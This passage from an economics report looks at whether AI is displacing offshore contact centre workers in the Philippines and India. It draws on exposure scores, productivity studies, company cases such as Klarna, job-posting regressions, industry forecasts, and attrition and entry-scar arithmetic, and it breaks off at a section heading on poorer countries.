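Here Aⱼ is the overlap for ability j, and Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ measure how much occupation k uses that ability and how important it is to the occupation. An agent's job scores high because it depends heavily on understanding speech and text. A construction labourer's job depends more on strength and coordination, which overlap little with those applications.

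The complementarity score, from Pizzinelli and colleagues, measures how much the nature of a job protects workers from replacement. It averages six features, including how much responsibility the job carries, how serious a mistake would be and how routine the work is. Cucio and Hennig call a score high if it is above the median for all occupations.

By this measure, 36% of Filipino workers are highly exposed. This group is made up of the 22% of the workforce whose jobs also have high complementarity, including teachers, managers and lawyers, and the 14% whose jobs have low complementarity, which puts them at the greatest risk of replacement. College-educated, urban, female and well-paid workers are the most exposed. The paper's detailed results show little difference in exposure by age, although its summary lists young workers among the most exposed. Older workers' jobs tend to have higher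 complementarity because more of them are managers.

Outsourcing has the largest share of jobs at risk of any service industry, mainly because 73% of its workers are contact centre information clerks, an occupation scored as having high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. The industry's result therefore depends heavily on those two scores. A level 1 agent who resets passwords and a fraud specialist get the same scores if they have the same occupation code.

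The scores rank jobs by risk but don't predict how many will disappear. Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all occupations would count as highly exposed however capable AI became. The scores also assume that an occupation involves the same tasks in the Philippines as in the United States. Cucio and Hennig think this probably understates the risk, because some jobs in developing countries are more routine. They cite a 2017 International Labour Organization study that put 89% of outsourcing workers at high risk of automation. The industry's headcount has since grown by more than half.

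The most worrying result for a displaced agent is that the high-risk group also includes secretaries, administrative clerks, accountants and telemarketers. Waiters, cleaners and food preparation workers have low exposure to AI, but their jobs pay far less. If AI reduces clerical hiring along with customer service, the jobs in the first row of the pay table become much harder to get, and the typical loss rises from about 20% towards 45%. Agents would also face a lot of competition, because more than three-quarters of the workers in the high-risk group work outside outsourcing.

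### A comparison with Mexico

Displaced agents could lose social insurance as well as pay, as data from Mexico show. In the third quarter of 2024, 12.6% of Mexican call centre workers and announcers were informal, compared with 54.6% of all Mexican workers, according to the country's economy ministry, the Secretaría de Economía. An agent who moved to a typical Mexican job would be about four times as likely to work without social insurance. This ratio is uncertain because the informal share for the occupation had been 20.7% three months earlier. The occupation also includes people who serve Mexican customers.

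The ministry's pay figure is less believable. Secretaría de Economía's *Workers who Provide Information by Phone (Call Center) and Annunciators* gives an average of 4,400 Mexican pesos a month for about 43 hours a week, well below the legal minimum for full-time work that year. Agents who didn't report their full pay may have pulled the average down, so it can't be used to measure a pay gap.

### What would make agents' losses larger or smaller?

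Whether a displaced agent can find another formal job probably matters most, as it did in Brazil. That depends on how many other people are looking at the same time. In 2021, firms in the largest call centre sub-industry averaged 1,043 workers per establishment, compared with 22 across the formal economy. When a site of that size closes in Metro Manila, its staff enter a very large labour market, but in a smaller city such as Bacolod they may outnumber the vacancies for clerks. Other jobs in the provinces also pay about a third less than in Manila, so provincial agents have more to lose if their firm pays them nearly as much as its Manila staff.

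The next risk factor is high pay relative to other available jobs. It puts experienced agents and specialists at greater risk of a large, lasting earnings loss than beginners, although beginners are probably more likely to lose their jobs.

Short tenure should reduce the loss, since Brazilian workers with only a few years in the job had much smaller lasting losses than long-serving ones. Being young protects workers less. Young workers change occupations more easily, but Brazilian men who lost a job before age 21 had some of the most persistent losses.

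English is the hardest feature to judge. It is a general skill that hotels, airlines and foreign employers also want, so it should help agents find other work. But outsourcing firms are among the largest employers of English speakers in the Philippines. If they stop hiring, many fluent speakers will compete for the remaining jobs that require English, and the extra pay for speaking it could fall for all of them.

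## Has AI begun to reduce offshore customer service jobs?

AI already does customer service work that would otherwise need thousands of people, but the number of offshore jobs was still growing at the last count. Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025, though the outsourcing industry as a whole grew about half as fast as in the three years before. In South Asia, job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI have declined relative to other advertisements since late 2022. AI probably explains part of both slowdowns, but nobody has separated its effect from the other likely causes.

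### How AI changes the number of agents

A simple formula gives the number of agents an account needs:

Agents = C × s × t / H

- C is the number of customer contacts a month.
- s is the share of contacts that reach a human.
- t is the agent time each of those contacts takes, in hours. An agent who handles two chats at once spends half an hour on each hour-long chat.
- H is the number of hours a month that each agent spends on contacts, after breaks, training and waiting.

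AI can change C, s and t. A chatbot that resolves a problem by itself lowers s, and software that drafts replies or looks up orders for the agent lowers t. Both make service cheaper, which may raise C, for example if the client starts opening its chat line at weekends.

The table shows two ways AI could change the earlier invented account of 100 agents and 100,000 contacts a month, assuming each contact initially takes six minutes.

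| | Before AI | AI mostly helps agents | AI resolves half the contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts a month | 100,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Share reaching a human | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Agent time per contact | 6 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Hours of human work | 10,000 | 10,920 | 8,167 |
| Agents, at 100 hours each | 100 | 109 | 82 |

Contacts grow by 40% in both cases, but employment rises by 9% if AI mostly helps agents and falls by 18% if it resolves half the contacts. To keep all 100 agents, the account would need about 128,000 contacts a month in the first case and 171,000 in the second. Time per contact goes up in the last column because AI handles the easy questions and leaves agents the hard ones, so longer calls can be a sign of automation.

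In an offshore country, C can also grow because clients move work there from their own countries. Philippine employment could then rise while the number of people doing customer service worldwide falls, so growth in the Philippines alone doesn't show that AI creates customer service jobs.

### When AI helps the agent

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI assistance for customer service agents, covered 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a US software company. Some worked for the company and others for outsourcing firms, and 89% were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. The typical chat took 40 minutes. An AI tool suggested replies and links to technical documents, and the agent decided whether to use them. The tool's developer had trained it to favour the way the company's best agents wrote.

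The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had few training places and a limited budget. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' output changed after they got the tool with how it changed among agents who didn't have it yet. They found that the tool raised issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 30% for less experienced and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little and the most skilled gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

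Agents seem to have learned from the suggestions, since they still worked faster than before when the software was down. Customers were more polite and asked for a supervisor less often. Attrition also fell, mainly among newer agents.

Resolving 15% more issues an hour reduces the time per issue by 13%, so an account with a fixed number of contacts would need 87 agents instead of 100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company made such a cut, because they had no data on wages or on its overall demand for labour. They note that a firm might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for software that replaces agents. The tool they studied predates ChatGPT, so 15% is a poor guide to what current software can do.

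Faster chats don't always reduce total work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba that gave some agents on its Taobao shopping site an AI assistant to diagnose problems and propose solutions. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. Each return adds to C and cancels some of the time saved.

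On Taobao, a chatbot deals with every customer first and passes on only some of those it can't help. Ni and colleagues measured how an AI assistant affected the human agents who took those chats. Agents with and without the assistant all received only chats the chatbot had passed on, so the experiment can't show how many jobs the chatbot had already made unnecessary.

Some companies report much larger time savings. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), an adviser at the cosmetics company used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now types a prompt. If every contact on an account took 64% less time, the number of contacts would have to rise to about 2.8 times its current level to keep the same number of agents employed. Savings this large are most likely where the old software was slow and clumsy, so they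 may not be typical.

### When AI replaces the agent

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of AI taking over support work. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all its chats. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). By November 2025 the company had raised the figure to 853 and put its savings at $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

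These figures measure work done, not people laid off. To match the assistant's total for the first month, 700 agents would each have had to finish about 3,300 conversations, or one every three minutes of a full working month, so the assistant was evidently answering a lot of quick questions.

Klarna then partly changed course. Critics said it had relied too heavily on AI, and in mid-2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Sacra describes plans to recruit some of these people from Klarna's own customers and have them log in when demand is high. Such flexible work would not replace a steady contact centre job.

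Klarna gave up the idea that it could do almost entirely without human agents, but the amount of work it attributes to AI kept growing. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the reversal when it uses Klarna as its example of a company that rolled automation back.

In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna also reported that its total headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while revenue had doubled. That figure covers all kinds of staff, and some of the decline came from a hiring freeze. It also excludes any agents who served Klarna's customers but worked for outsourcing firms, and those jobs are the most relevant here.

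Salesforce, a US software company, has been more direct about cutting support jobs. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut 4,000 customer service roles and needed fewer people (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). That figure doesn't show how many people lost their jobs and how many moved to other work, or which countries they were in. Both cases show that large companies can run support with far fewer people, but neither documents displacement in the Philippines or India.

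### What a contact costs

The price gap between AI and an offshore agent is smaller than the gap between AI and an American agent. Ravindran and colleagues collected 2026 prices from industry guides, some of them published by companies that sell AI phone services. They put the cost of an agent in India at 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including management and idle time, and the cost of a professionally managed AI voice service at 4 to 9 rupees a minute. For a six-minute call, that is about $0.56 to $1.41 for the agent and $0.28 to $0.64 for the AI.

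Ravindran and colleagues write that a human agent costs four to five times as much as AI, but the midpoints of their ranges, 14 rupees for the human and 6.5 for AI, differ by a factor of about two. Basic AI voice software costs 0.4 to 2 rupees a minute, but that price excludes setup, support and transferring calls the software can't handle.

Those failed calls matter because the client pays twice for them. Suppose an AI call costs a, a human call costs h, and AI resolves a share r of all calls. Sending every call to AI first costs a + (1 − r)h per call on average. This is cheaper than using only humans when:

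r > a / h

At the midpoint prices, a six-minute call costs 39 rupees with AI and 84 with an agent, so AI has to resolve at least 46% of calls to save money. The threshold is lower if the software passes difficult calls on quickly, and higher if agents then have to spend longer calming angry customers. AI easily resolves enough password reset calls to meet it. A client with mostly complicated complaints might find it cheaper to send them straight to agents in Manila.

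The threshold is much lower for American agents because h is larger. On cost alone, clients should automate work in their own countries first. Klarna's savings fit this pattern, at about $70,000 for each of the 853 agents. According to guides cited by Ravindran and colleagues, offshore agents in India and the Philippines cost roughly $6 to $16 an hour, or about $12,000 to $32,000 for a full-time year. Even if Klarna's savings built up over two years, most of them probably came from replacing more expensive labour. But companies have often sent their simplest contacts offshore, and those are the easiest for AI to resolve.

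The price of AI could also rise. Ravindran and colleagues report that the research firm Gartner forecasts that resolving a problem with AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, because AI companies will stop selling below cost and data centres will become more expensive. That is well above the price of a short offshore call today, but it would still be cheaper than most 40-minute calls, which cost about $4 to $9 with an Indian agent. Even a large price increase therefore wouldn't protect every kind of offshore work.

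### Philippine jobs are still growing, but more slowly

Quiambao reports that the trade association's count of contact centre and business process jobs rose about 4%, from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025. The association expects growth of roughly 3% in 2026, to about 1.73 million.

Employment figures for the whole outsourcing industry go back further. Employment grew by about 9% in 2022 and, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026), by 8.2% in 2023. The industry reported adding 135,000 jobs in 2024, which implies growth of nearly 8%. For 2025, The Straits Times gives 3.7% and Ammachchi gives 4.4%, but rounding could explain the difference.

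Ammachchi writes that job growth has slowed since generative AI arrived in late 2022. Most of the slowdown came in 2025, when growth halved after staying near 8% for the two years following ChatGPT's release. Companies may have needed that long to put AI to work, but the timing also fits other explanations, including clients delaying expansion because of US proposals to limit offshoring. If the industry had grown by 8% again in 2025, it would have ended the year with about 65,000 to 80,000 more jobs than it did. AI could explain some of that shortfall, but growth was also bound to slow somewhat in an industry that had added so many jobs since 2021.

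Ammachchi also points to revenue growing faster than employment, partly because of automation and contracts that pay for results. But revenue growth exceeded job growth by only 1 percentage point in 2023 and 0.6 points in 2025. The revenue figures are in dollars and not adjusted for inflation, which was higher than these gaps in both years, so real revenue per worker probably fell. The industry forecasts a wider gap for 2026, with revenue growing by 5.3% and jobs by 3.6%.

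Flat revenue per worker doesn't rule out a large effect of AI, because agents could be resolving more problems while clients negotiate lower prices. Counting the contacts each agent handles would avoid this problem, but the industry's published totals cover only revenue and jobs.

The industry's leaders no longer treat job growth as their main goal. In September 2026, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reported that Jack Madrid, the outgoing head of the main trade association, had described a shift from adding workers to building skills for AI and higher-value work.

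### Job advertisements in South Asia

The evidence of weaker demand for workers is stronger in India, but it comes from advertisements instead of job counts. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) used online job postings from six South Asian countries, nearly all of them from India, between 2020 and early 2025. It tested whether postings for occupations with high AI exposure changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using an equation of this form:

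ln Pₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + β · (Afterₜ × Exposureₒ) + eₒₜ

Pₒₜ is the number of postings for occupation o in month t. αₒ removes lasting differences between occupations, and λₜ removes anything that affects all occupations equally in a given month. Afterₜ is 1 from the release of ChatGPT onward and 0 before, and eₒₜ is the residual. A negative β means that postings for more exposed occupations fell relative to postings for less exposed ones.

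The World Bank found that job postings fell for workers exposed to AI, and that the fall came from occupations with low complementarity with AI, such as call centre agents, software developers and accountants. Demand for call centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators, who have little exposure to AI. Postings for lawyers, teachers and other exposed workers with high complementarity showed no such fall.

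Postings for an occupation can rise and still fall relative to others. They grew by an average of 41% in the most exposed occupations with low complementarity and 96% in the least exposed, so the exposed group ended up with 28% fewer postings than if it had kept pace. The 24% figure also may not be a direct measure of call centre advertisements. The equation fits one coefficient, β, to many occupations, so the World Bank may have calculated the figure from the difference in exposure between the two jobs.

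The World Bank separately estimated that job postings in business services grew 35% more slowly than in other occupations, and that wages fell by 8% relative to them. It used ChatGPT to identify the business services occupations and checked the list by hand. They include IT, software development and back-office work, so the 35% is not an estimate for contact centres. Readers could easily miss this in Ohnsorge (2026), a later presentation of the same results in *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, because it labels the group "BPO" and refers to job losses among younger workers. The data are job advertisements and the wages offered in them, so they don't measure layoffs.

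The timing of the decline is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. Postings for exposed occupations fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before most companies could have reorganised their work around it. Technology companies worldwide were also cutting back then, after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The monthly terms in the equation remove a slump that affects all occupations equally, but not one that mainly affects software and business services. Postings for lawyers and teachers did not fall, but this doesn't rule out a technology slump as a cause, because the technology boom had not inflated hiring in those occupations.

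Job advertisements can also fall because fewer people are quitting. A contact centre with 100 agents that loses 40 a year must hire 40 to stay the same size. If better software led five of those 40 to stay, hiring would fall by an eighth without any loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found lower attrition among agents with an AI tool, so this could explain a small part of the 24%.

Exports show no sign of falling demand for the industry's services. India's technology services exports kept growing rapidly through mid-2025, while hiring slowed. The World Bank interprets this as early evidence of higher productivity, which would mean that firms are selling more while needing fewer new recruits. Hiring has been especially weak at India's largest IT companies, which together added only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Ravindran and colleagues.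 Those companies mostly write and maintain software, so the figure is only weak evidence about contact centres.

### Which Philippine occupations grew more slowly?

A University of the Philippines study by Macarasig and a co-author compared each occupation's AI exposure with changes in its employment, real wages and unemployment risk between 2019 and 2024. The exposure scores come from descriptions of American jobs, so the researchers used software to find the Philippine occupations with the most similar tasks, then checked the matches by hand.

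Across all occupations, higher exposure to AI was associated with slower real wage growth but had no clear link to employment. In occupations with low complementarity, higher exposure was also associated with slower employment growth and a greater risk of unemployment. Contact centre agents are in this group, yet their industry grew quickly over the same period. The group also includes secretaries and administrative clerks, so slower growth in other occupations could explain the result. The relationship also varied with how closely an occupation was tied to the outsourcing industry.

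The study may therefore be better evidence about the clerical jobs that displaced agents would look for than about contact centres. But a comparison of 2019 with 2024 can't isolate the effect of AI. That period includes the pandemic, which disrupted office work and pushed more of it online, and only two years in which companies could have used ChatGPT. Wages in occupations with high exposure might have grown more slowly for reasons unrelated to AI.

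### Is cheaper service expanding the industry?

According to Rogelberg, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping offshore contact centres grow. His argument relies on the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal power worth using for more purposes. In Slok's view, cheaper customer service likewise leads companies to serve more customers through more channels.

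The growth in Philippine jobs fits this view, and so do companies' plans to expand there, since firms would have little reason to expand if they expected AI to replace most of their workers soon. Ammachchi reports that Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City with an expected 4,000 jobs, and that Omega Healthcare wanted to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 in 2026.

Slok's other evidence is weaker. He notes that unemployment fell between 2021 and mid-2026, from about 9% to 5% in the Philippines and from about 7% to 6% in India. But 2021 was a pandemic year, so unemployment would have fallen anyway. Even by the industry's own count, outsourcing employs only about 4% of Philippine workers. If a tenth of those outsourcing workers lost their jobs and none found other work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Many would take informal work and so not count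 as unemployed.

The paradox also applies less to customer service than to coal. People usually contact a company because something has gone wrong, such as a parcel going missing, and cheaper service doesn't make that happen more often. It may lead people to ask for help more often, and companies could make many more sales calls. But companies are less likely to find entirely new uses for contact centres than they were for steam engines. Much of the recent Philippine growth could instead come from clients moving existing work out of richer countries, which can continue only while there is work left to move.

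Total employment is also a poor measure of how many people lost their jobs. A net gain of 60,000 could mean that contact centres created 60,000 jobs and cut none, or created 100,000 and cut 40,000. The industry's count may still include workers on floating status.

Unions say that AI has begun to reduce these jobs. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) quotes John Kyle Enero of BIEN Pilipinas, a network of outsourcing workers, who says that AI has displaced both phone and non-phone agents. The network says it has documented plans to introduce AI that led to workers being put on floating status. In a larger case, the outsourcing firm TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 agents on floating status at several Philippine sites. Former employees blamed the loss of a contract with the US phone company Verizon, and their complaint, as Ammachchi describes it, does not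 link that decision to AI. Since 1,500 agents are less than 0.1% of the workforce, hidden displacement would change the overall picture only if there were dozens of similar cases a year.

A drop in hiring could be larger than hidden layoffs and is harder to see. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, cites an August 2026 Stanford study of US payroll records. The study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen behind that of their peers in other work, mostly because companies hired fewer of them. The researchers call the evidence descriptive, and it covers American workers. If the same happened in Manila, the industry could keep growing for a while even as it offered fewer first jobs than it otherwise would have.

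The Philippine totals for 2025 are more consistent with growing demand than with widespread job loss. Growth in demand could plausibly offset a 13% cut in the time each contact takes. It would be much harder to offset AI that handles two-thirds of contacts, as Klarna's did in its first month, because contacts would have to triple to keep the same number of agents. The latest full-year Philippine count is for 2025 and the South Asian postings data end in early 2025, so neither would show the effect of AI agents that companies have adopted since.

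## Would jobs go through layoffs or through fewer hires?

If AI reduces offshore customer service work by a few percent a year, firms can make nearly all the cuts by hiring fewer people, because so many agents leave on their own. Layoffs become likely when the work shrinks faster than agents leave, or when a client suddenly closes a large account. Published forecasts for India and the Philippines are for slow change. If they are right, most of the loss will fall on people who never get a contact centre job and who aren't counted in mass-layoff studies.

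### What the published forecasts assume

NITI Aayog's low forecast is 1.8 million Indian customer experience jobs in 2031 if nothing changes. In that scenario, AI raises productivity, India loses work to voice software in clients' own countries, and geopolitical instability adds to the losses. The optimistic forecast of 3.1 million assumes that translation and accent software lets Indian agents take over work now done in or near the clients' countries.

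NITI Aayog calls the low figure of 1.8 million both business as usual and the worst case, but a real worst case could be well below that. The think tank prepared the forecast with Nasscom and the consulting firm BCG, and its expert council included the head of the contact centre company Teleperformance in India. In the document, NITI Aayog argues for a national AI training programme. Contrasting a poor outcome under business as usual with a better alternative helps that argument, and the companies involved would benefit from publicly funded training.

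IBPAP, the main Philippine outsourcing trade association, originally aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. *IT-BPM industry lowers outlook* (Desiderio, 2026) reports that it lowered its projections for both jobs and revenue in July 2026. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) gives the new range as 1.85 million to 2.14 million jobs. IBPAP's members need clients and recruits to believe that the industry has a future, so its admission that jobs might decline is more persuasive than its growth target.

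| Scenario | Jobs at the start | Jobs at the end | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, nothing changes | 2–2.5 million (2023) | 1.8 million (2031) | −1% to −4% |
| India, optimistic | 2–2.5 million (2023) | 3.1 million (2031) | +3% to +6% |
| Philippines, slower growth | 1.89 million (2025) | 1.85 million (2028) | −0.7% |
| Philippines, accelerated growth | 1.89 million (2025) | 2.14 million (2028) | +4% |

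The cut in the Philippine target is weak evidence of an AI shock, because IBPAP may have dropped a target it was going to miss anyway. Punongbayan calculates in The Straits Times that reaching 2.5 million jobs would have required growth of 9.6% a year, when the industry grew only 3.7% in 2025.

Revenue per worker also rises by roughly 10% in both Philippine scenarios. Newsbytes.PH gives total revenue of $43.3 billion in the slower scenario and $50.5 billion in the accelerated one, compared with about $40.3 billion in 2025. The slower scenario loses 40,000 jobs and the accelerated one gains 250,000 almost entirely because clients buy different amounts of work. Neither scenario covers the case that worries agents most, in which each dollar of revenue requires far fewer workers.

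### How attrition absorbs a decline

Suppose a contact centre has N workers and yearly attrition a, and the firm needs its workforce to shrink by a share d. Then:

Hires = (a − d) × N, if d is smaller than a

Layoffs = (d − a) × N, if d is larger than a

A firm with 100 workers and 30% attrition hires 30 people a year to stay the same size. If it needs 5% fewer workers, it hires 25 and lays off nobody. The table extends the example and adds a centre with 15% attrition.

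| Yearly fall in jobs | Hires at 30% attrition | Layoffs at 30% attrition | Hires at 15% attrition | Layoffs at 15% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 15% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

Contact centre attrition is high enough that even the steepest decline in NITI Aayog's forecast, about 4% a year, would require no layoffs on this arithmetic. A much faster decline would require some. For example, if AI took over two-thirds of the work within three years and demand stayed flat, the workforce would have to shrink by about 31% a year, slightly more than it would through 30% attrition alone.

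When a workforce shrinks slowly, more people can miss out on a job than there are jobs lost, because high turnover would have opened each job to several people in succession. At a decline of 5% a year, a workforce of 100 falls to about 60 over ten years, and the firm hires about 200 people instead of 300. The loss of 40 jobs therefore means about 100 fewer hires. Many of those hires would have been experienced agents moving between centres, so fewer than 100 newcomers are shut out.

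### When attrition is not enough

Attrition falls when there are fewer jobs to leave for. In the US slump after the 2008 financial crisis, the number of people quitting dropped to extremely low levels along with job openings, as The Hamilton Project, a policy research group, noted at the time. Suppose a contact centre has 100 agents, and 30 leave each year, half of them to join a rival. If only that centre stopped hiring, it could cut 20 jobs in a year without layoffs. If its rivals stopped hiring too, the 15 agents who would have joined them would stay, and the same cut would require five layoffs.

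The choice also depends on how quickly AI replaces the work. A centre with 100 workers and 30% annual attrition loses two or three people a month. If a new AI system makes 20 workers unnecessary at once, a hiring freeze takes eight months to remove the surplus. Until then the firm pays people it doesn't need, at a total cost of about four months' wages for each of the 20 jobs. A firm that can lay people off for less has a reason to do so, unless it would soon have to recruit and train replacements as other agents quit.

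Account closures produce the most sudden surpluses. If a firm with 1,000 agents and 30% annual attrition loses an account with 50 agents, the other 950 jobs would produce about 24 vacancies a month, so the firm could in principle place everyone within about two months. If the lost account had 400 agents, the remaining 600 jobs would produce only 90 vacancies in six months, the longest that floating status can last. Even if 60 of the affected agents quit during that time, about 250 would still have no work.

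These figures assume that any agent can fill any vacancy, which is too generous. An agent in Bacolod can't easily take a vacancy in Manila, and a level 1 agent may not qualify to replace a fraud specialist. National employment could therefore decline slowly while some sites have mass layoffs. Large firms with many accounts in one city are best placed to avoid layoffs.

### Telling layoffs and reduced hiring apart

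Counting the laid-off people who are still out of work can understate the damage from layoffs, as a simulated labour market shows. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, modelled 300 people and 25 firms, with AI systems competing for the same openings. When firms could dismiss people, the arrival of AI left 12.2 fewer people employed on average. Fofanah then made dismissal so expensive that firms stopped doing it, and the loss fell to 5.0. Reduced hiring therefore accounts for 5.0 of the lost jobs and dismissals for the other 7.2.

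Yet only about four of the dismissed people were still out of work at the end of each run. The rest of the damage from layoffs fell on other people, because the dismissed workers competed with them for jobs. The parameters are invented, so the figures of 5.0 and 7.2 can't be used to estimate effects in Manila or Bengaluru. But the same thing could happen there if experienced agents who lose their jobs take openings that would have gone to school leavers.

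Payroll records make it simpler to separate layoffs from reduced hiring, because they show who joins a firm and who leaves. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study that Punongbayan cites, uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. Its August 2026 update, with data to June, sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

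The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. Layoffs and other departures became less common after 2022 in both the most and least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. The drop in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. These findings match the attrition arithmetic for a gradual decline, as do the weaker job advertisements in South Asia.

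Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution:

- Education explains part of the gap. In a separate comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which is no longer clearly different from zero.
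- Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample, which contains an unusually large share of big firms, than in national surveys.

Adjusting for education could remove some of AI's real effect, since AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge graduates learn from textbooks. The researchers also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that higher rates wouldn't obviously hurt only the young. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the update, they say they can't yet give a definitive answer about AI's role. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the full 19% should not be counted as its effect in a projection.

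The American pattern may not hold in offshore centres. Some clients are still moving work to the Philippines, which supports hiring there. But more Philippine jobs are in occupations that AI can automate, so the effect on newcomers could be stronger once clients stop moving work there.

### What a bad start costs

People who miss out on a first job in a contact centre don't have an earnings scar from displacement, since they never had the job. They may have an entry scar, a lasting loss from starting a career when good jobs are scarce. The best evidence comes from people who finished their education during recessions. Von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, gives the equation that researchers typically use:

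yᵢₛₜ = α + γₑ + βₑ · URₛₜ + θₜ + λₛ + εᵢₛₜ

Here yᵢₛₜ is the pay of person i, who entered the labour market in state s and year t, and URₛₜ is the unemployment rate there at the time. The main coefficient, βₑ, is the change in pay e years later for each extra percentage point of unemployment at the start. If βₑ is negative when e is 10, entering the labour market when unemployment is high still lowers pay a decade later. γₑ is the usual rise in pay after e years of experience, θₜ and λₛ remove differences between years and between states, α is a constant, and εᵢₛₜ is whatever remains.

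This design avoids a problem with mass-layoff studies, where employers may have chosen their weakest workers for layoff, because newcomers have no earlier employer. Some students do respond to a recession by staying in education or moving away, so researchers use the year in which a person would normally have graduated.

Kahn (2010), in *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, found some of the largest losses. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment, graduates started on wages 6% to 7% lower, and the loss was still measurable 15 years later, according to the White House's *Birth date, business cycles, and lifetime income*. But Kahn studied only white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989, just over 500 of them according to strategy+business. The deep recession of the early 1980s also strongly influences the result.

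Larger studies often find smaller losses, but the losses still last for years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2006), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, linked Canadian graduates to tax and employer data and found an initial loss of about 9% of annual earnings. In the published version, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2012) report that the losses last ten years. Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish (2013), in *A Lost Generation?*, used US earnings records and found initial losses of 4% to 7% for men and 3% to 5% for women for each percentage point of unemployment.

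Across this research, von Wachter puts the initial loss at 10% to 15% of earnings in a typical recession, when unemployment rises by 3 to 4 points, and finds that it fades after 10 to 15 years. A loss that starts at 12% and shrinks evenly to zero over ten years adds up to about 60% of one year's pay. Another American estimate, from Altonji, Kahn and Speer, is much lower. They found a first-year loss of 10% in a large recession but an average loss of only 1.8% a year over the decade, according to Equitable Growth's *Are the advantages of a college degree declining?*, which adds up to 18% of one year's pay.

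Both totals are well below the 1.4 years of pay that long-serving American men lost in mass layoffs when the economy was strong. The average lasting earnings loss from starting work in a weak job market is smaller than the average from a mass layoff, but in a slow decline many more people would have that smaller loss.

The losses last because a first job affects the jobs that follow. American workers typically have seven employers in their first ten years of work, and their wages rise by about 60% in that time, partly because they move to better-paying firms. Oreopoulos and colleagues found that graduates who started in a recession began at lower-paying employers and recovered only partly by moving. Kahn's explanation, reported in Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*, is that luckier graduates were building skills in their chosen field in the meantime.

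These figures come from temporary slumps across nearly all industries, so they may not fit a lasting decline in contact centres alone. After a recession, the employers that graduates had hoped to join start hiring again. A contact centre that has automated its simple calls may never need as many beginners, so young workers might not be able to recover in the same way. But in a recession nearly every employer cuts back, whereas a young Filipino who can't become an agent because of AI might still find an office job at similar pay, and would then have almost no lasting loss of earnings. If AI also reduces clerical hiring and the alternative is a shop job, the loss could be far larger than any in the recession studies.

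Schooling probably affects how long the loss lasts. According to IZA World of Labor's *Do youths graduating in a recession incur permanent losses?*, less educated people lose a lot at first but recover quickly, while highly educated people have a moderate loss that lasts. Rigid labour markets make the loss last longer. Philippine contact centres look for graduates, so the people they stop hiring are more likely to have a moderate, lasting loss.

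### Entry scars in poorer countries

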